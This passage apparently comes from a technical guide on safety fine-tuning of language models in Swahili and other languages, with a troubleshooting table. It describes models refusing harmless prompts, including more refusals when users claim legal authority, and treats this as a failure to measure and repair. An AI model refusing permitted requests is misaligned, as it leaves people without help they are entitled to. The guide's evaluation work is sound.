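A model's ability scores can stay the same while it writes unusable text. After on-policy self-distillation, Qwen2.5 7B scored 35.0% on MMMLU in Swahili, about the same as before, but Qin and colleagues found that 27.6% of its answers to harmful Swahili prompts were invalid. The untrained model failed on 99% of those prompts, so training did not cause this weakness. Harmless questions would probably expose it too.

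Swahili speakers should therefore read answers to harmless questions too, and record whether each is a refusal, a usable answer or neither. Automatic detection can help with larger numbers of answers, but it has to be designed for the language. The original refusal detector for OR-Bench works only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) built French and German keyword lists from what models wrote in those languages instead of translating the English list. It also found that models refused more when users claimed legal authority, so the test should include harmless requests from users who say they are police officers, lawyers or nurses.

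### Signs of trouble and what to change

No experiment here varied only the learning rate to measure its effect on ability, so that remedy is based on general experience with fine-tuning. The other remedies have at least some support above.

| Sign | Check first | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses twins in Swahili but not in English | Whether Swahili speakers agree that the twins are harmless | Swahili benign pairs with a refusal as the rejected answer |
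| It passes on twins but refuses other harmless prompts | Which wording the refused prompts share | Benign pairs of other kinds, such as short requests, role-play and professional questions |
| It refuses some harmless prompts every time | Whether sampling dropped these prompts from the training data | Helpful answers from a person or another model |
| A multiple-choice score falls below the guessing level | The raw outputs | A lower learning rate and general instructions in the mix |
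| Mathematics gets worse but instruction-following does not | A run without the general instructions | Better general instructions, including worked mathematics |
| Replies switch to English or become garbled | The share of each reply language at every checkpoint | An SFT term on good Swahili answers, or a base model that knows more Swahili |
| Harmful answers return after one of these repairs | Every language separately | New pairs sampled from the current model, with more harmful prompts among them |
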